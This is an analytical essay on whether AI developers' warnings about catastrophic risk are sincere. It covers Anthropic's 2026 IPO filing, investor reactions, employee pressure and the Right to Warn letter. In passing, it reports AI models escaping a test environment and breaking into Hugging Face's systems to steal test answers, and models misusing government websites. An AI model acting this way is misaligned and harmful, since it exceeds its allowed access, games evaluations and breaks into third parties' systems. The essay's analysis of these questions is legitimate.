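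In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else, and he proposes a second prospectus for the public. His criticism applies more to the prospectus as a form than to Anthropic, because Item 105 requires companies to disclose only what could make the investment risky. Harm to other people belongs in a prospectus only insofar as it might hurt the company, so Anthropic follows many of its warnings with a reminder that the event could adversely affect its business.

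Investors heard a more optimistic message in the roadshow, the series of presentations a company gives before it prices its shares. In the roadshow video, Amodei predicted that if people "do this right," AI could bring "an age of miracles" and solve problems that have lasted for millennia, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). He also said the company must manage the risks carefully. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements had been about a rival's business model, not danger.

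Anthropic's filing was vaguer about extinction than its executives had been, but more specific about failed safeguards, insurance and the difficulty of monitoring its models than any advertisement would be. It also put those admissions in one place where investors can hold the company to them. The filing therefore doesn't show that going public makes a company more or less candid overall.

### SpaceX and OpenAI

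SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, a record until Anthropic's IPO raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

| Developer | Status of its listing | Amount raised | Pages of risk factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, including xAI | Public since June 2026 | $75 billion | 38 of more than 250 |
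| Anthropic | On the Nasdaq since November 19, 2026 | $81.3 billion | 93 of 335 |
| OpenAI | Draft filed confidentially; listing expected in 2027 | None yet | No public prospectus |

SpaceX warned in its prospectus that Grok's brash style and its ability to create "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery" might damage the company's reputation and drive away users or advertisers. Gizmodo found no mention there of people who object to AI itself, although AI was arguably the main source of future revenue in the document. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such existential extremes in an IPO filing, which implies that SpaceX did not. Yet Musk has publicly put the chance of AI annihilating humanity at 10% to 20%, which overlaps with Amodei's estimate.

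The contrast is hard to interpret because SpaceX sells rocket launches and satellite internet as well as AI, so it had other risks to describe. But the two companies faced the same disclosure rules within five months of each other, and both had chief executives who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. The law evidently leaves a developer a great deal of choice about how much to say. A company has less of that choice if it has already said a lot in public. Anthropic had built its reputation on safety, and its warnings were already in the news, so leaving them out would have looked strange and given future plaintiffs evidence to use against it.

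OpenAI has no public prospectus to compare with Anthropic's. In June, the former Goldman Sachs analyst Michael Parekh noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had all filed drafts. By late October, he expected OpenAI to list the following year (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). OpenAI's lawyers can study how investors received Anthropic's wording. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included mock risk factors, one of which was that employees would "scare the hell out of everyone on a random Tuesday."

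### Founders whom shareholders can't outvote

Baum noted in 2018 that founders who keep voting control of a company can resist shareholders who want it to put profit first, but may choose not to. Anthropic is a good test because its public shareholders have almost no power.

Buyers in Anthropic's IPO got Class A shares, with one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. Even if every outside shareholder voted the same way, they could not elect one director against the founders' wishes. Because Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people the company affects and against its stated purpose,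 the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. That duty gives them a legal defense for an honest statement that lowers the share price.

In its prospectus, Mowshowitz thinks, Anthropic's founders played down both the danger of AI and their willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he is right, shareholders' votes don't explain why they held back, because no public shareholder could vote yet.

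Even investors with few votes can influence a developer that may have to raise money again, because it has to care what they think its shares are worth. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its funds before the IPO at $131 billion. Even if Anthropic kept all of the $81.3 billion from the offering, it would have a little over a quarter of what it has promised to spend. Revenue will pay for some of the rest, and Mowshowitz says the company was already profitable. Investors also ask about these commitments. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* wanted the S-1 to show how much of the company's computing capacity for 2027 and 2028 was already under contract.

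The trust's members don't gain when the share price rises, which might let them speak more freely. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he considers it a good governance body rather than a safety body.

There is some evidence that Anthropic resists pressure from investors. In November, the month of its IPO, Amodei asked Congress for rules that would slow the company down. But the rules would slow its rivals equally, and Mowshowitz found that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone. The company tells investors in its prospectus that it will lose to competitors if it fails to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. A founder who believes this has a reason besides personal wealth to protect the share price.

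Voting control lets founders pursue their own priorities, whatever those are, even when investors object. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of the votes at Meta, whose shares fell about 11% in one day in October 2025 after the company said it would spend more on AI. He kept spending, and shareholders could not stop him, but there is no sign that he used the same freedom to talk more about the dangers of AI.

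### Penalties for exaggerating

To attract investors, some companies overstate their use of AI, a practice known as AI washing, by analogy with greenwashing. The SEC announced its first AI-washing cases in March 2024, against two investment advisers. Delphia, which had falsely claimed to use its clients' data in its AI, paid $225,000. Global Predictions, which had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, paid $175,000. Later that year, the investment firm Rimar Capital and two of its executives agreed to penalties totaling $310,000.

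In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people still handled most of the orders. The SEC imposed no fine. The consequences can be much worse when prosecutors see outright fraud. In April 2025 they charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases. According to the indictment, the automation rate was effectively zero, and contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere completed the purchases by hand.

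All of these companies were small, and their claims concerned the present. An investigator could establish the truth by counting how many orders a person had handled. None of the cases involved a forecast about superintelligence or a claim that a future model would be safe, where no such count is possible. The fines were also trivial beside the sums at stake for a leading developer. In the earlier example of a company that could earn $200 million by understating a risk, a certain fine of $225,000 would change almost nothing. Lawsuits by shareholders are a bigger threat, because the damages grow with the size of the offering. (Consumer-protection law and newer laws on AI can also penalize false claims.)

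### What share prices reveal

Investors have reacted sharply to an AI mistake at least once. In February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope. Shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by nearly 8% in a day, a loss of about $100 billion in market value. Investors were already worried that Google was falling behind Microsoft, and the error seemed to confirm this, so they were probably reacting to Google's competitive weakness rather than to the inaccuracy itself.

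Researchers usually measure such reactions with an event study. They estimate how much a company's shares would have moved with the rest of the market on a given day, then subtract that from the actual movement. The method requires a share price, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was publicly traded in September 2026, when Anthropic staff were warning about extinction, or in early October, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had misused government websites. The closest substitute was prediction markets, where people bet on Anthropic's value. Mowshowitz estimates that they fell by about 4% on disappointing third-quarter revenue figures. A similar calculation for the days around the warnings would be informative.

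The offering went very well. People familiar with the plans had told Axios that the September uproar would not delay it (Primack, 2026, *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar*). Anthropic had planned to charge $70 to $78 a share. It settled on $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (AP, 2026, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*), over 50% more than in its last private funding round, in May. The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*).

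The warnings plainly did not frighten investors away. It's unclear whether they lowered the price, because nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company without them. Most of the warnings were also already known by late October, and prices tend to move on surprises. The 34% jump doesn't measure investors' enthusiasm for candor either, since banks usually set the price of a new issue somewhat low, and Ritter's data show that US offerings have risen by nearly a fifth on average on their first day. Still, the result is what the comparison with government bonds would predict, because the risk of extinction gives investors little financial reason to avoid the shares if they believe the warnings and none if they don't.

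The high price also weakens the law that made Anthropic's lawyers so careful. Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares have fallen below the offering price, which was $83. Someone who paid $111.50 and watched the shares drop to $90 could recover nothing under that section, even if the prospectus had been misleading.

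## How do employees and recruits influence public statements?

Employees of leading AI developers usually get part of their pay in shares, so they have some of the same reasons as other investors to welcome an optimistic message. But they know things that outside investors don't, such as what unreleased models can do and what executives say about them in private. Recruits choose an employer partly by its reputation, which gives a company a reason to say what the people it wants to hire would like to hear. Staff can press managers to change a policy or the way the company describes it, and current or former employees can contradict the company in public.

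### Why one researcher matters more than one customer

Managers at AI developers have more reason to listen to a few dozen unhappy researchers than to a few dozen unhappy subscribers. A subscriber who cancels a $20-a-month ChatGPT plan costs OpenAI $240 a year. A researcher who knows how to train a frontier model is much harder to replace, because few people have done it, and may well go to a rival.

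Employees also make it more likely that a lie will come out. In the earlier example, a company that privately put the risk of catastrophe at 10% gained by telling the public 1%, unless the chance of exposure was above 20%. Suppose that 1,000 employees have read the memo with the real figure, and that each of them independently has a one in 4,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one does is

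1 − (1 − 1/4,000)^1,000 ≈ 22%

so the company does better to tell the truth. If confidentiality agreements cut each person's chance to one in 10,000, the total falls to just under 10% and the lie pays again. The company could get a similar result by showing the memo to fewer people.

Equity discourages employees from speaking candidly even if nobody threatens to take it away. Someone with $20 million of a developer's shares loses $200,000 if a public warning lowers the share price by 1%. Guggenheim (2026) wrote in *AI & Tech Brief* in July that the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic included many "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires". Once they can sell their shares, wealth may instead make them more candid, since a person with $20 million in the bank doesn't need the job.

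Some employees feel they have to quit before they can speak openly. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk freely about the risks of AI, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

Researchers may not stay scarce. Semafor reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing 80% of Anthropic's code and proposing directions for research. If models take over most of the work, a developer will depend less on its researchers' goodwill, and fewer people may know what the company is doing.

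### Project Maven

Baum cites Google's work on Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in military drone footage, as a precedent for staff pressure. Google did not advertise the contract. In 2017 emails that The New York Times obtained, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google Cloud, advised colleagues to avoid any mention of AI "at ALL COSTS" when they announced it. She expected the press to seize on weaponized AI to damage Google. When journalists revealed the project in March 2018, Google said its software flagged images for people to review and was for non-offensive uses only.

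More than 3,000 employees then signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept published leaked emails showing that Google's business staff expected such work to grow to $250 million a year. At the start of June, Greene told employees that Google would not renew the contract. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, as well as surveillance that violated international norms.

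Employees very probably caused the change in Google's public message. Greene reportedly told them that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Outside academics had also petitioned Google, but unlike employees, they could not resign from it. Google also gave up little, because even $250 million a year would have been about 0.2% of its parent company's 2017 revenue. Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it.

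Staff achieved less when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in 2026. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. OpenAI made its deal with the Pentagon anyway, though its employees' questions helped get the contract rewritten days later. Refusal had become much more expensive since 2018, as Anthropic had just lost all its federal business.

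### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and that anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. A non-disparagement agreement can forbid even criticism that is true and reveals nothing private, as the former OpenAI researcher William Saunders points out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign and expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

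The agreement also forbade people to say that it existed, so outsiders could not tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the threat and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents that he had signed, which gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week of the first story, the company told former staff that they would keep their equity, and it released them from the non-disparagement terms unless those terms were mutual. Saunders was not satisfied, because OpenAI had still not said whether it might bar its critics from ever selling their shares, which would make equity in a private company of little use to them.

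After former employees talked and a journalist found the documents, OpenAI changed both its policy and its account of the policy within days, which leaves little doubt about the cause. That July, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses, and said that people who had signed them were free to raise safety concerns.

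### The Right to Warn

On June 4, 2024, soon after the OpenAI dispute arose, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously.

In the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", current and former employees of AI companies argued that developers know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could disclose these risks, they said, but broad confidentiality agreements prevented them. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks were not yet regulated. The signatories asked companies to commit to four principles, and William Saunders,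 one of the signatories, set out what each principle would allow staff to discuss.

| What the company would promise | What staff could discuss |
|---|---|
| Not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity | Public facts and their own opinions |
| To let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Confidential information related to the concern |
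| To support open criticism, including in public | Confidential information related to the concern, except trade secrets and other intellectual property |
| Not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels fail | Any confidential information related to the concern, but no more than necessary |

Saunders thinks a company could easily imitate these commitments without honoring them. It might set up a hotline to a single board member, who could identify callers and bury anything embarrassing. Or it might invite staff to post about their safety work, "warts and all", and quietly reprimand those who post anything negative. He wanted the independent body to be credible enough to announce, without giving details, that it had received several complaints and thought the company was behaving irresponsibly.

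OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, that it agreed rigorous debate was crucial, and that it already had an anonymous hotline. Later that year, it published its policy on raising concerns. In October, Anthropic added to its safety policy a promise that non-disparagement clauses would not prevent people from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clauses existed.

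These steps cover most of what the signatories wanted on non-disparagement and some of what they wanted on anonymous reporting. Neither company appears to have promised not to punish employees who leak confidential information as a last resort, which is the hardest of the four requests for a company to accept. The letter probably contributed to the changes, but Vox had embarrassed OpenAI less than three weeks before the letter came out, and nobody can cleanly separate their effects.

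### The letter that executives signed too

Two years later, AI employees could warn about the technology alongside industry leaders. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on July 28. The page lists 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, and the count passed 1,200 within about a day. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" this work.

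The AI workers were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026).

The companies took this position willingly, without staff forcing it on them. Anthropic had already said in June that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Both companies endorsed the letter almost immediately. Executives and staff also had the same reason to worry. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two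 of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test.

The letter made it less risky for a developer to speak first, because it is much less likely to lose customers to a rival over a warning that the rival's senior people have also signed. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the letter partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate.

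To get so many signatures, the drafters had to be vague. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, objected to the opening statement that a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2–20% chance of destroying civilization or a chance of more than 90%, and that nobody would accept such wording from engineers who disagreed similarly about a bridge. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the criticism in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, agreed that the sentence was too soft. But he thought the drafters were right to be ambiguous about how bad things could get, because a more explicit letter would have had fewer and less important signatories. The ambiguity means readers can't tell how large a danger any signatory had in mind.

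Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count by Andrew Trask, who divided the signatures by each company's headcount on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its DeepMind division. Anthropic's staff may worry more about AI than people at other companies. They may also have found it easier to sign something with their chief executive's name on it.

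The letter most clearly influenced the wording of later statements. When Amodei called for an actual slowdown in September, he described his goal as "pacing the frontier" and linked to the letter.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had signed the July letter, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima. He resigned from Anthropic on September 8 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. In a post quoted in *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026), he also wrote that executives choose moderate words when they talk to journalists but admit in private that they are afraid.

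Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested, so he told Axios that he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned equity in OpenAI, which his warning could have made less valuable. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it doesn't show that he was right. He had worked at Anthropic only briefly and not in a safety role. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he feared that the race would eventually make it cut corners.

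Colleagues still at Anthropic gave Coxon's account some of the authority it had lacked. Hubinger, the company's head of alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct, and Joe Benton, another safety researcher there, called the account "broadly accurate". According to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026), most headlines left out Hubinger's caveat that he considered the risk from current models low and was worried about future ones that could improve themselves.

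Coxon's first post had 169 million views by September 13. Jan Leike's similar message on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had about 6 million, although he was far more senior, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about 1 million. paddo thinks the difference was that people inside the companies confirmed what Coxon said. But *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, which left little time for endorsements to build an audience. Lichtenberg attributes the difference to public anger about data centers, which had grown sharply since February. He also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep encountering it, whether or not it is true. The number of views doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

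Anthropic's official response was an ordinary corporate statement that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Its chief executive was much less guarded. On September 12 he published his call for a slowdown, and the next day he told CNN that he mostly agreed with Coxon. That same day, the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quoted him saying "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks.

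Coxon's resignation probably did not cause the call for a slowdown. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he made it because AI progress had sped up greatly since about the summer, as AI helped to build its own successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. An executive might not want to credit someone who had just quit in protest, but the timing supports Amodei's account. Pachocki had published a similar appeal on September 6, two days before Coxon resigned, writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which he is unlikely to have decided in the four days after Coxon resigned.

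Amodei would have had no reason to make the CNN remark if Coxon had kept quiet. Once an interviewer raised the subject, he had to either contradict his own head of alignment science or agree in public.

Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger more than about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might include a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Senator Moreno included Amodei's remark among the statements he held against Anthropic a few weeks later, and the company did make a new commitment to outside evaluation, so paddo's conclusion that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing" is too harsh. However, outside evaluation was not what Coxon had resigned to achieve.

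### Reputation or pay?

If reputation matters to recruits, it should affect where they choose to work. The best-known figures come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers in technology. It found that Anthropic kept 80% of its employees through their second year, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to move to OpenAI.

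The ranking fits the idea that researchers prefer a company with a reputation for caution, but there are other explanations. DeepMind almost matched Anthropic, and some of its British staff reportedly had noncompete agreements that kept them from working for rivals for up to a year. People also stay where their shares are gaining value. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and at $1.5 trillion when it went public 20 months later, so an employee who left early could have given up a fortune, whether or not they cared about safety.

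Job offers that people turn down are better evidence of what they value. In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to hire researchers from its rivals with very large pay packages. Altman said that some included signing bonuses of $100 million, though Meta disputed his account. Amodei said that Anthropic would not match individual offers and that many of its staff had turned Meta down. A researcher who refuses an extra $10 million must value something about their current job at least that much. It could be the company's honesty, but it could also be good colleagues, access to computing power or a belief that the shares will soon be worth more.

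A better test would compare how many candidates accepted a company's job offers just before and just after its reputation changed, while pay stayed about the same. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and Coxon's resignation would both suit this test, especially as Coxon had called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). Developers must have these figures but don't seem to publish them.

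### Do safety-minded staff make a company look better than it is?

Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar said in a PBS interview carried by TPT that Coxon had left OpenAI for Anthropic because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Critics could argue that such a reputation can grow even if the company isn't careful. It attracts people who care about safety, outsiders take their presence as a sign that the company is careful, and the improved reputation attracts more of them.

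How much outsiders can learn from the presence of such people depends on how many would leave if the company became careless. Suppose 95% would stay another year at a careful company and 90% at a careless one. Learning that a researcher has stayed should then raise the odds that the company is careful by a factor of only 95/90, or about 1.06. If only 30% would stay at a careless company, the same news should more than triple the odds.

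Coxon gave a reason to suspect that few employees would leave. He wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Someone who believes this can put up with almost any disappointment as long as the company's rivals look worse.

Staff who stay can still criticize their company in public, as Hubinger did when he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Saunders observed that praise from employees "rings hollow" if they can't say anything else in public. By the same reasoning, Hubinger's criticism makes it easier to believe him when he says that the company is trying its best. According to State of AI, a company that deliberately hires people who take extinction seriously will sometimes hire someone who acts on that belief. Anthropic's staff therefore have some power over the company,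 because they are best placed to damage its reputation.

So far, employees have mostly used their influence to confirm a danger that Anthropic already talks about. It would be harder for them to contradict the company about something it wanted to hide, such as a failed safeguard, and confidentiality agreements apply most strongly to that kind of information.

Staff who believe in a danger can also make a company's statements more sincere without making them more accurate. People who think AI may kill everyone are presumably more likely to apply to Anthropic than people who think the idea is silly, so when its researchers agree about the risk, outsiders should not count each of them as independent confirmation. A developer known for dismissing the danger will likewise tend to attract recruits who dismiss it, and they will have little reason to object when it tells the public there is nothing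 to fear.

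## Are warnings about catastrophic AI sincere, promotional or both?

When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, "This is not a marketing stunt." A month later, Serazio (2026) answered in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that a warning can be honest and still work as advertising.

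### Why a warning might help a company

Michael Serazio, a communication professor at Boston College, argues that warnings about catastrophic AI imply the product is extraordinarily powerful: "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails." He thinks this implication helps persuade people to adopt a technology that many of them dislike.

The inference that warnings about extinction help sell AI is weaker than it sounds. Many extinction scenarios involve an AI that doesn't do what its owners want, which customers would not want in an office assistant. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes including efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If the prospect of extinction attracted customers, advertisers would probably have used it more.

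His argument applies better to investors, because a company that wants to be among the most valuable in history has to claim that its technology is among the most powerful. He notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the open letter of March 2023 in which Elon Musk and others called for a pause in AI development. But investors also saw sales rise, and growth like Anthropic's would attract capital whatever its chief executive said about extinction. Its revenue was running at $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times its pace at the end of 2025, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026).

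Some investors would prefer to hear less about danger. According to Kahn, the investor Gavin Baker criticized Amodei on a podcast in August for turning the public against AI. Baker worried that this was making business difficult for AI companies and wanted Amodei to present a more positive image.

Another possible motive, alleged by critics, is regulatory capture. Amodei replied to Baker and Sacks that Anthropic tries to give smaller competitors an advantage by favoring rules that exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. Warnings can also backfire by alarming governments. In June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Officials may have had their own reasons, but a company that describes its product as potentially catastrophic makes such restrictions easier to justify.

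### Safety talk and present harms

Critics also suspect that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discrimination and job losses. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, looked at how OpenAI's vocabulary had changed. They collected 424 articles from the company's website, published between December 2015 and July 2025, and 30 research publications that used some form of the word "ethics". They grouped related words into 75 concepts, so that "safe", "safety" and "safely" counted as one, and tallied each concept by year. They also read the passages about ethics themselves. These are some of their counts for the website:

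| Concept | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Alignment | 5 | 57 | 37 | 40 | 18 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics in any form. The article that used the word most announced a new chief compliance officer whose job title at Uber had included it. OpenAI's staff used the word more often when they wrote for academics, in 31 of the 180 publications Wilfley and colleagues reviewed. They conclude that OpenAI engaged in ethics-washing, in which a company uses ethical language to protect its reputation without letting that language constrain its actions.

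The counts support a weaker conclusion. "Safety" covers protecting children and filtering offensive answers as well as preventing extinction, so many of the 687 mentions could be about present harms. Mentions of alignment, the concept in the table closest to loss of control over AI, fell between 2022 and 2024, while mentions of safety rose more than tenfold. An article can also discuss discrimination without using the word "ethics".

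Word counts can also mislead in more basic ways. The researchers noticed that "policy" appeared 143 times in 2017 mostly because it is a technical term in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by trial and error. Showing ethics-washing would also require comparing OpenAI's words with its conduct, which the researchers leave to future work.

### Fears older than the companies

The fear that machines would take over arose long before anyone had such a machine to sell. Alan Turing raised the possibility in a 1951 lecture. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." The organization that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute opened in 2000, ten years before DeepMind.

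Several founders also voiced concern before they had products. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." Amodei helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, almost five years before he co-founded Anthropic. That paper, however, is about accidents and uses a cleaning robot as its main example.

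These early statements can't have been aimed at customers, but OpenAI's founders still needed donors and researchers. In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly could not, and suggested that someone other than Google should develop it first. The email, which came out years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, matches what Altman was saying in public. But Musk feared AI and had a fortune to give away, so Altman had a reason to write it whether or not he meant it.

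Altman's tone changed as his company grew. In November 2023 he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct." His essay *The Intelligence Age*, published in September 2024, did not mention extinction, and about a week later OpenAI announced that it had raised $6.6 billion. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay about AI in October 2024, when Anthropic was also seeking investment. Both men emphasized AI's benefits while their companies were raising money, which would be surprising if warnings attracted capital.

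One online critic thinks Altman used fear to win support for OpenAI and then dropped it once safety became expensive. That could explain the change, but it implies that warnings were no longer useful to him by 2024. Anyone who holds this view needs a separate explanation for why he started talking about slowing down in 2026.

### What the heads of larger companies said

For years, executives at the companies with the most AI to sell mostly dismissed the danger. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Mark Zuckerberg answered "more hysterical." Jeff Bezos called the idea overhyped in 2018. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told *Wired* that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up," and Nvidia's Jensen Huang compared AI to a microwave oven. Google's Sundar Pichai, however, told an interviewer that year that humanity might at some point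 lose control of the technology.

Zuckerberg seems to have thought warnings about AI were bad for business. According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world, so he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings.

By 2026 the claim that large companies dismiss the risk needed qualifying. Meta's chief scientist and senior people at Google had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to Anthropic's Jack Clark's newsletter. Axios reported in December that Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. DeepMind belongs to one of the world's largest companies, and Musk's SpaceX is also very large.

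Axios did not name Nadella, Huang, Zuckerberg or the heads of Amazon and Apple among the backers of the slowdown. Zuckerberg had reportedly raised concerns about mandatory testing with Trump a few months earlier. Most of the backers run frontier AI laboratories, while the heads of companies that also sell chips, phones, cloud computing or advertising were largely absent.

A warning would promote a laboratory's product less well once all its rivals had endorsed it, because it wouldn't make that product sound more powerful than theirs. This weakens the argument that the laboratories converged on warnings because warnings work as promotion. The dismissals, in turn, are only weak evidence that the warnings are sincere. They show that a profit-seeking executive would not obviously choose to talk about extinction, but Amodei's customers, investors and staff might reward such talk even if Nadella's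 would not.

### A bad motive doesn't make a warning false

AI developers have an interest in warning people about catastrophic AI, just as smoke alarm sellers have an interest in warning people about fires. The warnings can still be true, but the seller's motive affects how much listeners can learn from them.

Suppose you put the chance that advanced AI is extremely dangerous at 10%, and then a developer warns you about it. If the developer would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, your estimate should rise to

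(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.30) = 25%

If you then learn that the developer would have given the warning 90% of the time in either case, because warnings are good for business, your estimate should go back to 10%. It should not fall to 2%. The developer's motive removes one piece of evidence for the danger without supplying any against it, and you still have whatever you can learn from people who sell nothing. (The same calculation applies to an executive who would call the danger hysterical whether or not it was real.)

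A critic needs evidence about the technology to show that a warning is wrong. Crilly (2026), in *Security expert*, reported that a security expert considered Anthropic's dire warnings about its own AI pure hype. Other experts can test that view by trying to reproduce what Anthropic says its models can do, but not by asking whether the company benefits from the publicity.

Serazio writes that "The risks can be real," but that warnings from Coxon and Amodei are part of the sales pitch, "intentional or not." Because his claim is about the effect of the warnings, it could be true even if everyone who issued one was sincere. Good evidence that warnings reduce sales and investment would refute it, but nobody has measured that.

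### What would reveal a company's motives

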